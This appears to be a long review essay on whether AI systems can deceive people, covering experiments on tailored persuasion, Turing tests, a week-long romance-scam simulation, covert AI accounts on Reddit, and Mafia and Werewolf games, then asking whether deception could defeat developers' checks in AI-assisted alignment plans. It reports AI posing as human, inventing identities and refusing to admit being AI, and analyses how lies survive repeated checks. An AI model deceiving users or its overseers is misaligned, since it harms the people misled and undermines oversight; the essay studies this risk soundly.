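The most recent experimental comparison of AI and human tailoring is *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026). Participants saw short social media posts for cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts. In the first study (658 participants), students and graduates trained in behavioural science wrote the rest. In the second (642 participants), ordinary Americans wrote the rest for people like themselves, with $10 prizes for the most successful posts.

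GPT-4.5's posts raised more than the human ones in both studies, mainly because they were better appeals in general. They received 14.2% of the bonus per post compared with 12.7% in the first study, and 13.3% compared with 10.5% in the second. Tailoring posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity made no clear difference to donations in the first study. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% and generic ones 11.1%, but GPT-4.5's posts were the same as in the first, so its tailoring had not improved. Readers in the second study also rated its tailored and generic posts as about equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7).

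| Experiment | Format | Data about the person | Tailored AI messages compared with generic ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Ten-minute debate | Six background facts | Possibly better; inconclusive |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One 200-word message | Up to nine background and political facts | No benefit found |
| Matz and colleagues | Single messages | Psychological profile | More influential |
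| Caffier and colleagues, both studies | Post of up to 280 characters | Age, sex, politics, religiosity | Rated about equally persuasive |

These experiments suggest that a few demographic facts add little to an AI message that is already persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Psychological data look more promising, though the evidence comes mostly from static messages. Pooling earlier experiments does not settle whether personalisation helps, because Hölbling and colleagues found only one study that explicitly used it. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts say that their result does not show that tailoring cannot work, and that they expect a benefit to appear with better models or methods.

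If tailoring does work, telling people about it may not protect them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings on political ads matched to the reader's personality. The matched ads kept a persuasive advantage despite the warnings.

### When the average is a poor guide

Accurate knowledge of a group can still produce a badly chosen message. Suppose 60% of first-time car buyers worry most about cost and 40% about safety. A seller who knows this and talks only about cost will choose the wrong subject for 40% of buyers. A seller who knows nothing about the buyers but briefly mentions both will at least touch on what matters most to each of them. This may be why generic messages often do as well as tailored ones. Because individuals differ from the average, GPT-4's success at predicting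 average effects in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments is weak evidence of how well it could predict one person's reaction. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the version of that study published in *Nature* in 2026, similarly warns against confusing predicting people's responses with understanding people.

Models may make this problem worse by exaggerating how alike the members of a group are. Hackenburg and Margetts cite evidence that training on human ratings pushes models towards the most common view in each group, so that all Democrats, for example, seem to hold the same opinions. Messages based on this exaggerated similarity can seem stereotyped. The same research compared nine models' answers with the opinions of 22 American demographic groups, and none of the models reproduced the range of views accurately, even when told to answer as a member of the group.

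A wrong guess about a reader can also hurt a message more than a right guess helps it. In Caffier and colleagues' second study, readers rated GPT-4.5's posts 4.55 out of 7 when it had tailored them to the wrong kind of person, about 0.4 points below its generic posts. Ratings of human-written posts did not clearly fall when the posts were mismatched, perhaps because people had tailored them less heavily. The mismatches were extreme, however. An older, religious, conservative man would see a post written for a young, secular, liberal woman. A model guessing from someone's writing would usually get at least some of these facts right.

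Knowledge about a person can also make an AI seem more attentive without making it more persuasive. In experiments reported in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and sense of empathy but had no consistent effect on whether they donated. Even the effect on people's feelings may be modest. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Their sense of closeness to it and their view of its competence depended more on repeated contact than on whether it had any information about them.

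Models probably know least about the people who appear least often in their training text. Most of the strongest results come from studies of Americans or of people writing in English online. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that models can predict the outcomes of many economic field experiments but have blind spots where gender, ethnicity or social norms are involved. Li and colleagues note that researchers have done too little to check psychological measurements by AI across cultures. In the manipulation experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, Indian participants mostly responded differently from British and American ones, so a model that expected Indian listeners to react as Americans do could easily choose the wrong approach.

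## Deception sustained over a whole game or relationship

If the car buyer comes back with a mechanic's report, the seller has to stay consistent with what he told her before. He said the engine just needed a tune-up, so he cannot now say he had always suspected something worse. If he claimed to have driven the car to work for years, he cannot mention buying it at auction last month. Each new detail gives her more to check, so he may do better to say little.

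To sustain a deception, the deceiver needs a stable false identity, a memory of what it has said, answers to suspicion, and a sense of when to stay silent. The chance of being caught also grows with the number of exchanges. If each exchange carries a 2% chance of a slip that ends the deception, the chance of surviving n exchanges is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for 10 exchanges, 36% for 50 and 2% for 200. If the deceiver can explain away three slips in four, the risk per exchange falls to 0.5% and the chance of surviving 200 exchanges rises to 37%, so recovering from mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. The listener's trust may also change over time. Claude's influence shrank over the course of the ten-question quiz, but people may give a friend of several days the benefit of the doubt.

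### Passing as a person

An AI that poses as a friend or a fellow player first has to pass as human. The Turing test, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, measures whether a machine can do this. In the three-party version, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then says which is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) call the test a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive people.

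Researchers ran 1,023 five-minute games with 284 undergraduates and online workers, who took turns as the interrogator and as the human who answered questions. They then ran 396 games of 15 minutes with 205 more online workers. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

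| System | Chosen as the human after 5 minutes | Chosen as the human after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

A figure above 50% means interrogators picked the machine more often than the real person. The people were ordinary volunteers who had not been told to play a character. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if given the same persona, so some of the AI's lead may come from better instructions.

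It is unclear how much a longer conversation helps the interrogator. Only Llama and ELIZA took part in both the 5-minute and 15-minute games, because GPT-4.5 was no longer available for the longer ones. Online workers judged Llama, rather than the person, to be the human 65% of the time after five minutes and 56% after fifteen. The 95% interval for that drop runs from about −2 to 20 points, so the effect of time could be large or zero.

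Most interrogators made small talk, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Those who said something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions guessed right most often. Neither knowing about language models nor using chatbots frequently helped. The undergraduates did somewhat better than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life.

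In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do it. A newer model seems to have managed both. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 a description of their experiment and had it write its own instructions for passing as a Finn. They expected it to fail, because everyday Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish and is scarce in training text. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the AI for the human and 3 were undecided.

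Those games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each, so the conversations were short. The sample was also small. Only 33 judges decided, so the true rate of correct answers among such judges could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. Judges who went by style did worse than chance, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign that the writer was human. Questions about memories, feelings and tastes worked slightly better. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear.

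Friends should be harder to fool than strangers, because they can compare a message with years of earlier ones. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), an AI system used ten years of private messages to impersonate one of the researchers to that person's friends and colleagues. The friends picked the real researcher over the AI in 13 of 20 rounds. In 10 other rounds, the AI and a friend both imitated the researcher, and the interrogators chose the AI as the real researcher 7 times. Chance could explain either result. The confidence interval for the 20 rounds runs from about 43% to 82%, so the friends may have been guessing, or they may be able to identify the researcher about four times in five.

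The game also left out much of what a real impostor would face. Players had up to ten minutes to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The topic was meant partly to prevent questions that test shared memories, such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" Wellyanto and colleagues cite a separate study in which AI imitations failed with people who knew the target but did far better with strangers.

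### A week of messages

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) tested whether an AI could keep up a false identity for a week. It studied romance-baiting scams, in which criminals spend weeks befriending or courting someone before steering them into a fake investment. Participants believed they were in a study of online relationships and agreed to text two people for at least 15 minutes a day each. One of the two was an AI built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

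Of the participants, 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the human. They also trusted the AI more overall (P = 0.007). The difference was clearest in emotional trust and how connected they felt to their partner. The difference in how reliable the partner seemed could be due to chance.

Only 22 of the 32 people enrolled finished the study, so the percentages represent about 10 people who complied with the AI and 4 who complied with the human. Because everyone talked to both partners, the comparison depends on those who complied with only one of them. If all 4 who complied with the human also complied with the AI, 6 people complied only with the AI and none only with the human. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If even one of those 4 did not comply with the AI, the result misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If nobody complied with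 both, the split is 10 to 4, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

The trust scores are firmer evidence, because they measure each participant's degree of trust. Together, the results support the claim that an AI can pass as a person for a week with a small, mostly university-educated group and win at least as much trust as briefly trained people do, but not the claim that it would get two and a half times as much compliance.

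The two requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, which people may have found more useful. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues expect that real scammers would do better. The AI also did not have to hold participants' interest from the start, because they had promised to keep talking.

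Several participants in the experiment briefly doubted that their partner was human, but nearly all of them decided that it was. The AI sometimes forgot things, even with software built to help it remember earlier days. It forgot a participant's name and introduced itself a second time, but people readily accepted an apology for being forgetful. In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues instructed three commercial models to pose as human and then asked them directly whether they were AI. None admitted it in any of 300 attempts.

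When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were, but that bias alone cannot lead 20 of 22 people to the right answer. The week's messages must have contained clues that participants overlooked or excused while they had no reason to look for an AI. A long deception may therefore depend on the listener never seriously asking whether they are talking to an AI.

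The study covered only the trust-building stage of a scam, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% handled first contact and trust-building, then passed targets to senior colleagues who extracted the money. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT daily, for tasks such as translating messages and drafting replies. None described an AI that ran the whole trust-building stage alone.

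### Invented identities on Reddit

Gressel and colleagues' participants had agreed to join a study, and they learnt the truth at the end. University of Zurich researchers, however, ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025 without the users' consent. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments. The researchers measured success by "deltas", which users award to comments that have changed their view.

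*How Far Did They Go?* analyses the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release. In 42.9% of them, the AI claimed an identity of its own. It appealed to personal experience in 64.7% of comments but to formal credentials in only 3.9%. Personal experience suits a deceiver because an anonymous stranger's experiences are harder to check than their credentials. The system also used people's posting histories to infer their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics.

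The experiment tested sustained deception less than its four-month length suggests. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so an account hardly ever had to return and defend its story. Each account posted an average of about 46 comments, which a suspicious reader could have checked for contradictions. But the analysis classified comments individually, so it did not test whether each account kept to one life story.

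The researchers' main ethical failure was to deceive people for an experiment without their consent. They acknowledged breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and apologised, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that they had checked every comment for harm. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), one account posed as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Anyone persuaded by such an account was relying on invented personal experience. The moderators, who have helped other researchers, learnt of the experiment only after it had ended.

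The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal and declined to block publication. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that an ethics committee had recommended changes to the plan, but its decisions were not legally binding. It also reports that the researchers later chose not to publish. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* says the board had approved arguments based on values, and the experiment went well beyond what was approved.

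The lack of a publication limits what anyone can learn from the results. The released archive has about 250 fewer comments than The Decoder's total. It does not record which of several models wrote each comment or whether that model had personal information about the reader, so outsiders cannot tell which model or method did best. The system also wrote 16 candidate replies to each post and had another model choose one, so its success reflects heavy selection as well as skill at writing. Even a complete archive could not show how much the false identities helped, because the researchers did not randomly assign them.

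### Hidden roles in Mafia

In the party game Mafia, everyone has reason to look for an impostor, whereas Reddit users had little. Two of ten players are secretly the mafia. Each day, all the players talk and then vote someone out. Each night, the mafia kill one of the other players, who are called bystanders. The bystanders win if they vote out both mafia, and the mafia win once they make up half of the remaining players. A mafia player has to pose as a bystander throughout, remember past accusations and votes, and answer suspicion in front of everyone.

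*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 Mafia games among GPT-4o players with 28 games among American online workers, recorded by earlier researchers. Another model, GPT-4 Turbo, read each game up to the end of a given day, with the eliminated players' roles removed, and guessed which two players were mafia. The table shows how often it got at least one right. The last column gives the success rate, in a ten-player game, of guessing at random among the players the mafia hadn't killed, since the mafia kill only bystanders.

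| Transcript up to | AI games | Human games | Informed guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% (11 of 35) | 46% (13 of 28) | 38% |
| Day 2 | 51% (18 of 35) | 57% (16 of 28) | 42% |
| Day 3 | 69% (22 of 32) | 74% (17 of 23) | 46% |
| Day 4 | 78% (7 of 9) | 63% (5 of 8) | 52% |
| All transcripts | 52.3% (58 of 111) | 58.6% (51 of 87) | – |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the AI players deceived better than people, because the judge found them less often. It also named both mafia members less often in the AI games (8.1% compared with 12.6%). But the overall gap of 6.4 points could easily be due to chance. Its 95% interval would run from about −8 to 20 points if all 198 transcripts were independent, and the real uncertainty is greater because a four-day game appears four times.

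The later days matter most for sustained deception. The AI's advantage was 15 points on day one and about 5 on days two and three, and by day four the judge identified the AI mafia more often than the human mafia. This reversal is based on 17 games, and one different verdict would change either group's detection rate by more than 10 points. It is weak evidence that AI players become easier to detect over time, but it contradicts the paper's statement that the advantage held regardless of the day.

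The AI players also wrote far more, averaging 269 messages of 110 words per game (about 29,500 words), compared with 73 messages of 6 words (about 430 words) in the human games. The human players barely made a case for themselves, and a few odd remarks may stand out more in 430 words than in 29,500. Kao and colleagues argue that length cannot have overwhelmed the judge, because it became more accurate as transcripts grew. But each night's killing also leaves fewer suspects, which makes the judge's task easier whether or not it can follow a long conversation.

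The AI players could choose at any moment whether to write or wait. They averaged about 27 messages each per game, compared with fewer than 8 for people, so there is little evidence that they were good at judging when to stay silent. But a quiet player might have attracted suspicion among such talkative ones.

Using a model as the judge is a further weakness, because a transcript that misleads GPT-4 Turbo might not mislead a person. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine AI models tried to tell whether speakers in recorded dialogues were human or machine, and averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for people. Several labelled nearly everything human. Finding a liar in a written game is a different task, but a judge with a similar bias could make either group look like better deceivers. The AI mafia were also hiding from AI bystanders, so they did not deceive any human players.

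### Telltale signs in Werewolf

AI players may also leave traces of deception in what they write. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, looked for such traces in 150 Chinese games of Werewolf, a version of Mafia with extra roles, played by 12 AI models. To avoid confusing deception with the duties of special roles, they compared ordinary wolves, who must hide their identity, with ordinary villagers.

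The wolves used slightly more words expressing certainty and also more expressing uncertainty. They seemed to use more emotional language, but nearly all of the difference came from the word *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Ratings by three people who did not know the players' roles are easier to interpret. On scales from 0 to 3, wolves scored 0.42 points higher for explaining themselves more than necessary and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as fair or reliable.

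Five AI judges then saw a few labelled examples from other games and tried to tell wolves from villagers by a single statement. They were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is better than the 54% people average when judging strangers' lies, but people in those experiments had no labelled examples to help them.

Being a wolf seems to affect a model's language even when it tries to sound like a villager. Cui and colleagues took 200 moments from real games and had six models write the next speech. Given the same public conversation, models told that they were wolves but should speak as villagers used more words expressing certainty than models told that they were villagers. The instructions changed both the role and the aim, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

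Wolves may become easier to detect as a game goes on. A score based on emphatic words ranked a random wolf above a random villager 56% of the time after one speech and 64% after three. This increase resembles the trend in the Mafia games, but it depends heavily on the word *tai*, and players who speak three times may differ from those who speak once.

These signs are associated with playing a wolf, but they don't prove that a player is lying. Nobody checked whether any statement was false, and wolves can tell the truth and villagers can make honest mistakes. There were also no human players for comparison, so it is unclear whether people playing wolves would give themselves away the same way.

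### Which parts have been tested on people

| What the deceiver has to do | Evidence with people | Evidence only among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Pass as a person | Strong for chats of 5 to 15 minutes with strangers | – |
| Pass as a particular person to friends | Inconclusive | – |
| Keep up a false identity for a week | 22 participants; the AI's lapses of memory did little harm | – |
| Answer suspicion | Good for direct questions and passing doubts | Suspicion from a whole group over several days |
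| Hide a role from players who are looking for it | – | Mafia and Werewolf, with no clear advantage over people |
| Judge when to stay silent | – | Mafia, where AI players wrote far more than people |

The Turing-test interrogators knew they were looking for a machine but had only minutes to find it. The people who texted for a week had time but no reason to investigate, and once they had one, nearly all identified the AI. The AI mafia and wolves faced opponents with both time and a motive, but those opponents were also language models.

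## Whether these skills suffice for deception below general human ability

The AI players in those Mafia and Werewolf games deceived only other language models, so the case that AI can deceive people rests mostly on tests of one skill at a time. A common argument moves from the separate skills to deception as a whole:

1. Deceiving someone depends on persuasion, theory of mind, plausible falsehood and knowledge about people.
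2. AI already matches or exceeds people at these skills.
3. A system can have these skills without reaching human level in general capability.

It concludes that AI could deceive people effectively while still below human level in general.

These four skills are enough for deception only if they are nearly everything deception needs and a system can use them all together. Otherwise, an AI could have all four and still be unable to deceive, just as someone with perfect eyesight may be unable to drive. The claim that AI matches people at these skills is also only partly true. AI beats expert persuaders in short typed conversations and roughly ties with people at writing false news, but o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what a guarded listener wanted.

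### Where the argument comes from

Writers on AI risk were discussing versions of this argument online by 2020. They reasoned that persuasion does not require general human-level ability, that progress in language models directly improves AI persuasion, and that software can learn from millions of conversations, more than any human persuader could hold.

Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, argues that AI might become good at persuasion early. Persuading someone requires planning over minutes or hours, while running a company requires planning over months. Short tasks are also easier to train for, because the result comes quickly. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute practice conversations with people earning $20 an hour. Barnes also guesses that persuading most people depends more on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and a show of empathy than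 on careful argument or consistency.

Barnes then estimated the chance that each of three kinds of persuasive AI would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods.

| Kind of AI | What it could do to about half of the people who used it | Barnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | Win more trust than any other source for the next few days, even after a warning that it might lie | 15% |
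| Companion | Influence their opinions, after some months, as much as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | Become the adviser they turn to on questions they cannot check | 30% |

Barnes called these numbers "very made-up". Five years later, AI has overtaken expert persuaders in short conversations while still struggling with long, open-ended work, which is roughly the order of events the essay considered possible. But in the experiments with debaters, the AI moved agreement by about 13 points and most of that faded within months, which is far from making half of its listeners trust it above everyone else.

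The best-known statement of the idea is an October 2023 post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. Altman predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He was comparing two superhuman levels, so his prediction could come true without supporting the argument above. AI might first reach human level in general, then become superhuman at persuasion, and only later become superhuman at everything else. In that case, no system below human level would have been an unusually good deceiver.

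Altman has since put more weight on unintended persuasion. According to the introduction to *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, he worries more about accidental AI persuasion than an intentional takeover. Barnes describes how this persuasion could arise if developers train models on whether customers like the answers, since the models may learn to tell people what they want to hear. By Park and colleagues' definition, a model that regularly caused false beliefs this way would be deceiving its users, although nobody had told it to.

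### Why the order matters for safety plans

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. One plan for aligning very capable systems is to get help from AI of roughly human ability, whose work people can still check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a version of this plan. The company wants an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, and says it could also do safety and alignment research.

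The plan works only if people can rely on what the AI assistants tell them, either because the assistants have no tendency to mislead anyone or because people would notice if they did. The second safeguard lets developers safely use a system whose aims they are unsure of, as long as it is too weak to fool them. If the ability to deceive arrives before general human-level ability, developers lose this safeguard early, perhaps before the assistants are good enough at research to be much help. If it arrives later, there is a period in which the assistants are useful and their deception is still easy to detect.

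In their paper on debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues write that AI systems with the wrong objectives could use persuasion to influence the people whose job is to audit them. Their experiments established the persuasive ability but did not test it on anyone doing an audit. Tadepalli describes a related fear, that an AI which cannot yet act in the world on its own might convince people to act for it.

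### What "below human level" means in late 2026

A system's ability varies between fields, so its general capability can't be compared with a person's on a single scale. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question in geometry, by disproving a major conjecture. Few human mathematicians ever do anything comparable. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an index that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

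The gaps are wider in work without a clear right answer. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that Epoch's own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results as they would mark an employee's. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work. The models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. Fable 5.1, for instance, produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow.

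Newer models have not closed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models met the employee standard on any of the tasks. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on these tasks, though the two scored almost the same on Epoch's index, so models with similar results on even a broad set of tests can differ greatly in practical ability.

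OpenAI's experience with its own research is similar. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company's AI agents now complete 46% of staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), puts the success rate at 79% for monitoring model training but only 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

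A workable definition of "below human level" is therefore that a system cannot do all of a skilled professional's job to that professional's standard, even if it outperforms experts at parts of it. The best models of late 2026 are below human level in this sense, but they don't resemble a person of low ability, since one of them may have more mathematical knowledge than anyone who supervises it.

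Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a different threshold, which is whether a model is as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 almost meets it. This definition deliberately leaves out dealing with other people, so meeting it is neither necessary nor sufficient for being able to deceive them.

If human-level general capability means being able to do a professional's job, persuasion clearly does not require it. The models that beat the debaters and canvassers came before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which still fell short of Epoch's standard. It is less certain that deception as a whole can be done without that capability. Hong reports that the models relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. A car seller with these faults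 would stick to his first story and might not notice which detail worried the buyer. It is unknown whether models have the same faults when they deceive, but if they do, the faults would have many chances to show in a long deception.

### Abilities missing from the list

The four skills are enough to tell one convincing lie to one listener. At least three other abilities matter once the listener has time to think.

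Consistency over time is the most obvious weakness. In the week-long texting experiment, the AI forgot a participant's name and introduced itself twice, and people forgave these mistakes. That supports Barnes's guess that persuading most people takes little consistency. But those participants liked their partner and kept no notes. In an office, a false figure in January's report has to agree with March's spreadsheet, or a colleague who suspected nothing may notice the mismatch.

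A deceiver also has to be aware of what he has given away. If the seller says that the car "hardly ever stalls now", he has told the buyer that it used to stall, and he needs to realise this before she asks. The closest evidence suggests that AI models are weak at this. Models in Ackerman's game were poor at recognising what they themselves did not know when they answered without written reasoning, and in MindGames o3 revealed facts that worked against its own case. Neither experiment measured whether models notice what they have revealed, and newer models that reason before answering may well do better.

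Finally, a deceiver needs to know what the listener can check. The tune-up story may work on a buyer who knows nothing about engines, but it is likely to fail if her brother is a mechanic. An honest mistake by GPT-6 Astra suggests that models can find this hard. Hong and colleagues at Epoch had Astra run a small experiment on other AI models. Astra allowed those models so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who looked at the settings could see the real cause. A system that overlooks such a visible flaw in its own work probably has a poor idea of what a careful reader would find.

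These abilities are harder to separate from general capability than persuasion is. Staying consistent depends on memory, and keeping track of what one has revealed depends on being able to review one's own work. Knowing what a mechanic can check takes something close to a mechanic's knowledge of engines. How much general capability a deception requires therefore depends on the target. Someone who knows very little about cars can mislead a first-time buyer, but probably only another engineer could mislead a team of engineers with a workshop.

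A system whose abilities are uneven enough might still know more than its target in the one subject that matters. A model that has solved an 80-year-old math problem could easily know more than the person reading its proof. However, such a lead is hard to exploit in mathematics, because software can check a formal proof line by line. The same is partly true of programming, where running a program tends to expose a false claim that it works. AI's biggest leads over people tend to be in subjects where answers are easy to verify, probably because developers can train models more effectively when they can score answers automatically.

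### One lie and many checks, or many lies and one success

A deceiver with high scores on separate skills can have very different chances of success, depending on what it has to achieve. The figures in the following table are invented.

| What the deceiver needs | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One lie has to survive 20 independent checks, with a 95% chance of surviving each | 0.95²⁰ | 36% |
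| The same, with a 99% chance of surviving each | 0.99²⁰ | 82% |
| One success in 20 independent attempts, with a 10% chance each time | 1 − 0.90²⁰ | 88% |
| The same, with a 5% chance each time | 1 − 0.95²⁰ | 64% |

The success rate a deceiver needs depends on whether every attempt must succeed or only one. A deceiver who passes each check 95% of the time will usually fail at least one of 20 checks, and would need to pass each one about 99.5% of the time to have a 90% chance of passing them all. When one success is enough, a deceiver with a 10% success rate will usually succeed with at least one of 20 people, and one with a 1% success rate has an 87% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. Cheap software can therefore make up for a lack of skill by making many attempts when only one needs to succeed, but this doesn't help with a single lie that must pass every check.

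These calculations assume that the checks and attempts are independent, but real ones often are not. Suppose nine in ten lies are good enough to pass any check, while the tenth has an even chance of passing each one. The average lie still passes 95% of individual checks, but about 90% of lies now pass all 20, because the checkers all share the same weakness. Checks therefore protect people best when they differ from each other.

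The outcomes of repeated attempts can also be correlated. If one person in ten is easily fooled and the rest never are, trying 20 randomly chosen people once each succeeds at least once 88% of the time, but trying one randomly chosen person 20 times succeeds only 10% of the time. A failure can also end the whole effort. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 20% chance of alarming someone who then stops all further attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts falls from 88% to 33%.

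| Real situation | Which case it resembles | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scam messages to thousands of strangers | Many attempts, one success | A few victims pay for all the failures, and strangers rarely compare notes |
| The sale of one faulty car | One lie, few checks | The buyer decides quickly and may never see the seller again |
| A false identity among colleagues | One lie, many checks | Every shared memory, document and mutual friend could expose it |
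| An invented scientific result | One lie, many checks | Other researchers try to build on it and find that it does not work |
| Swaying a national election | Neither | One convert is worth little, so the average effect on everyone matters |

Most persuasion experiments resemble the car sale. One listener has one conversation and gives an answer within minutes, usually without looking anything up. AI's results in those experiments are therefore good evidence about quick deceptions, and fairly good evidence about mass scams, which can succeed with weaker skills. They are much weaker evidence about a lie that has to hold up among colleagues for a year. The best direct evidence about long-running lies still comes from the 22 people who texted an AI for a week.

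### How developers differ from experimental subjects

How easily AI could deceive its developers matters for the plan to use AI for alignment research. Developers have advantages that participants in experiments lack, but they also spend far more time with AI.

| | Participant in a persuasion experiment | Developer who works with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | One conversation of about 14 minutes | Much of the working day, for months |
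| Ways to check a claim | Mostly what they already know | Rerun the task, compare several systems, test the result |
| Subject | A question that the researchers chose | Usually their own speciality |
| Feedback | Often none before they answer | Fast when code fails, slow or absent for questions of judgement |
| Attitude to the AI | A stranger in a chat window | A tool they chose and already depend on |

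Being able to check what an AI says helps developers a great deal. In the experiments with advisers that were always wrong, participants who saw the correct answers were much harder to persuade than those who did not. Developers eventually see the correct answer for much of what AI tells them. They also tend to know their subject, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

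Heavy use of AI agents makes it harder to check all their work. OpenAI says that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. According to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), the company estimates that agents do three days' work for every day that a human researcher does. If a working day is eight hours, a researcher who spent two hours a day checking those 24 hours of work would have five minutes for each hour of it. The researcher would have to accept most of the work on trust or after automatic tests.

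That trust may be reasonable in some areas and misplaced in others. Barnes's assistant gains influence by being right whenever the user knows the answer, so that the user also believes it when they do not. People choose human advisers in much the same way. Extending trust like this is risky even with an honest AI, because OpenAI's and Epoch's results show that a model can be reliable at well-defined tasks and poor at open-ended ones. It would be riskier still with a system whose honesty was in doubt, since a record of working code is little evidence that the accompanying advice is sincere.

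Regular contact could also make up for the way persuasion fades. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. Barnes had similarly argued that an AI does not need to persuade someone permanently if they come back before the effect wears off, and developers come back every day. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, the covert chatbot had little influence, probably because its subject so rarely came up, but in an AI laboratory the question of whether the AI's own work is sound comes up every day.

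Developers may not be neutral listeners either. A forum essay, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, argues that the heads of AI companies could be much easier than most people for their own systems to persuade, because they expect AI to turn out well and are biased in favour of what they helped create. The essay gives no data for this claim, but it fits one result from the conspiracy experiments, in which people rated an AI's arguments as stronger when it defended a theory they already half believed. But AI companies also employ people to look for faults in their systems, and those people are probably harder to convince than a typical volunteer.

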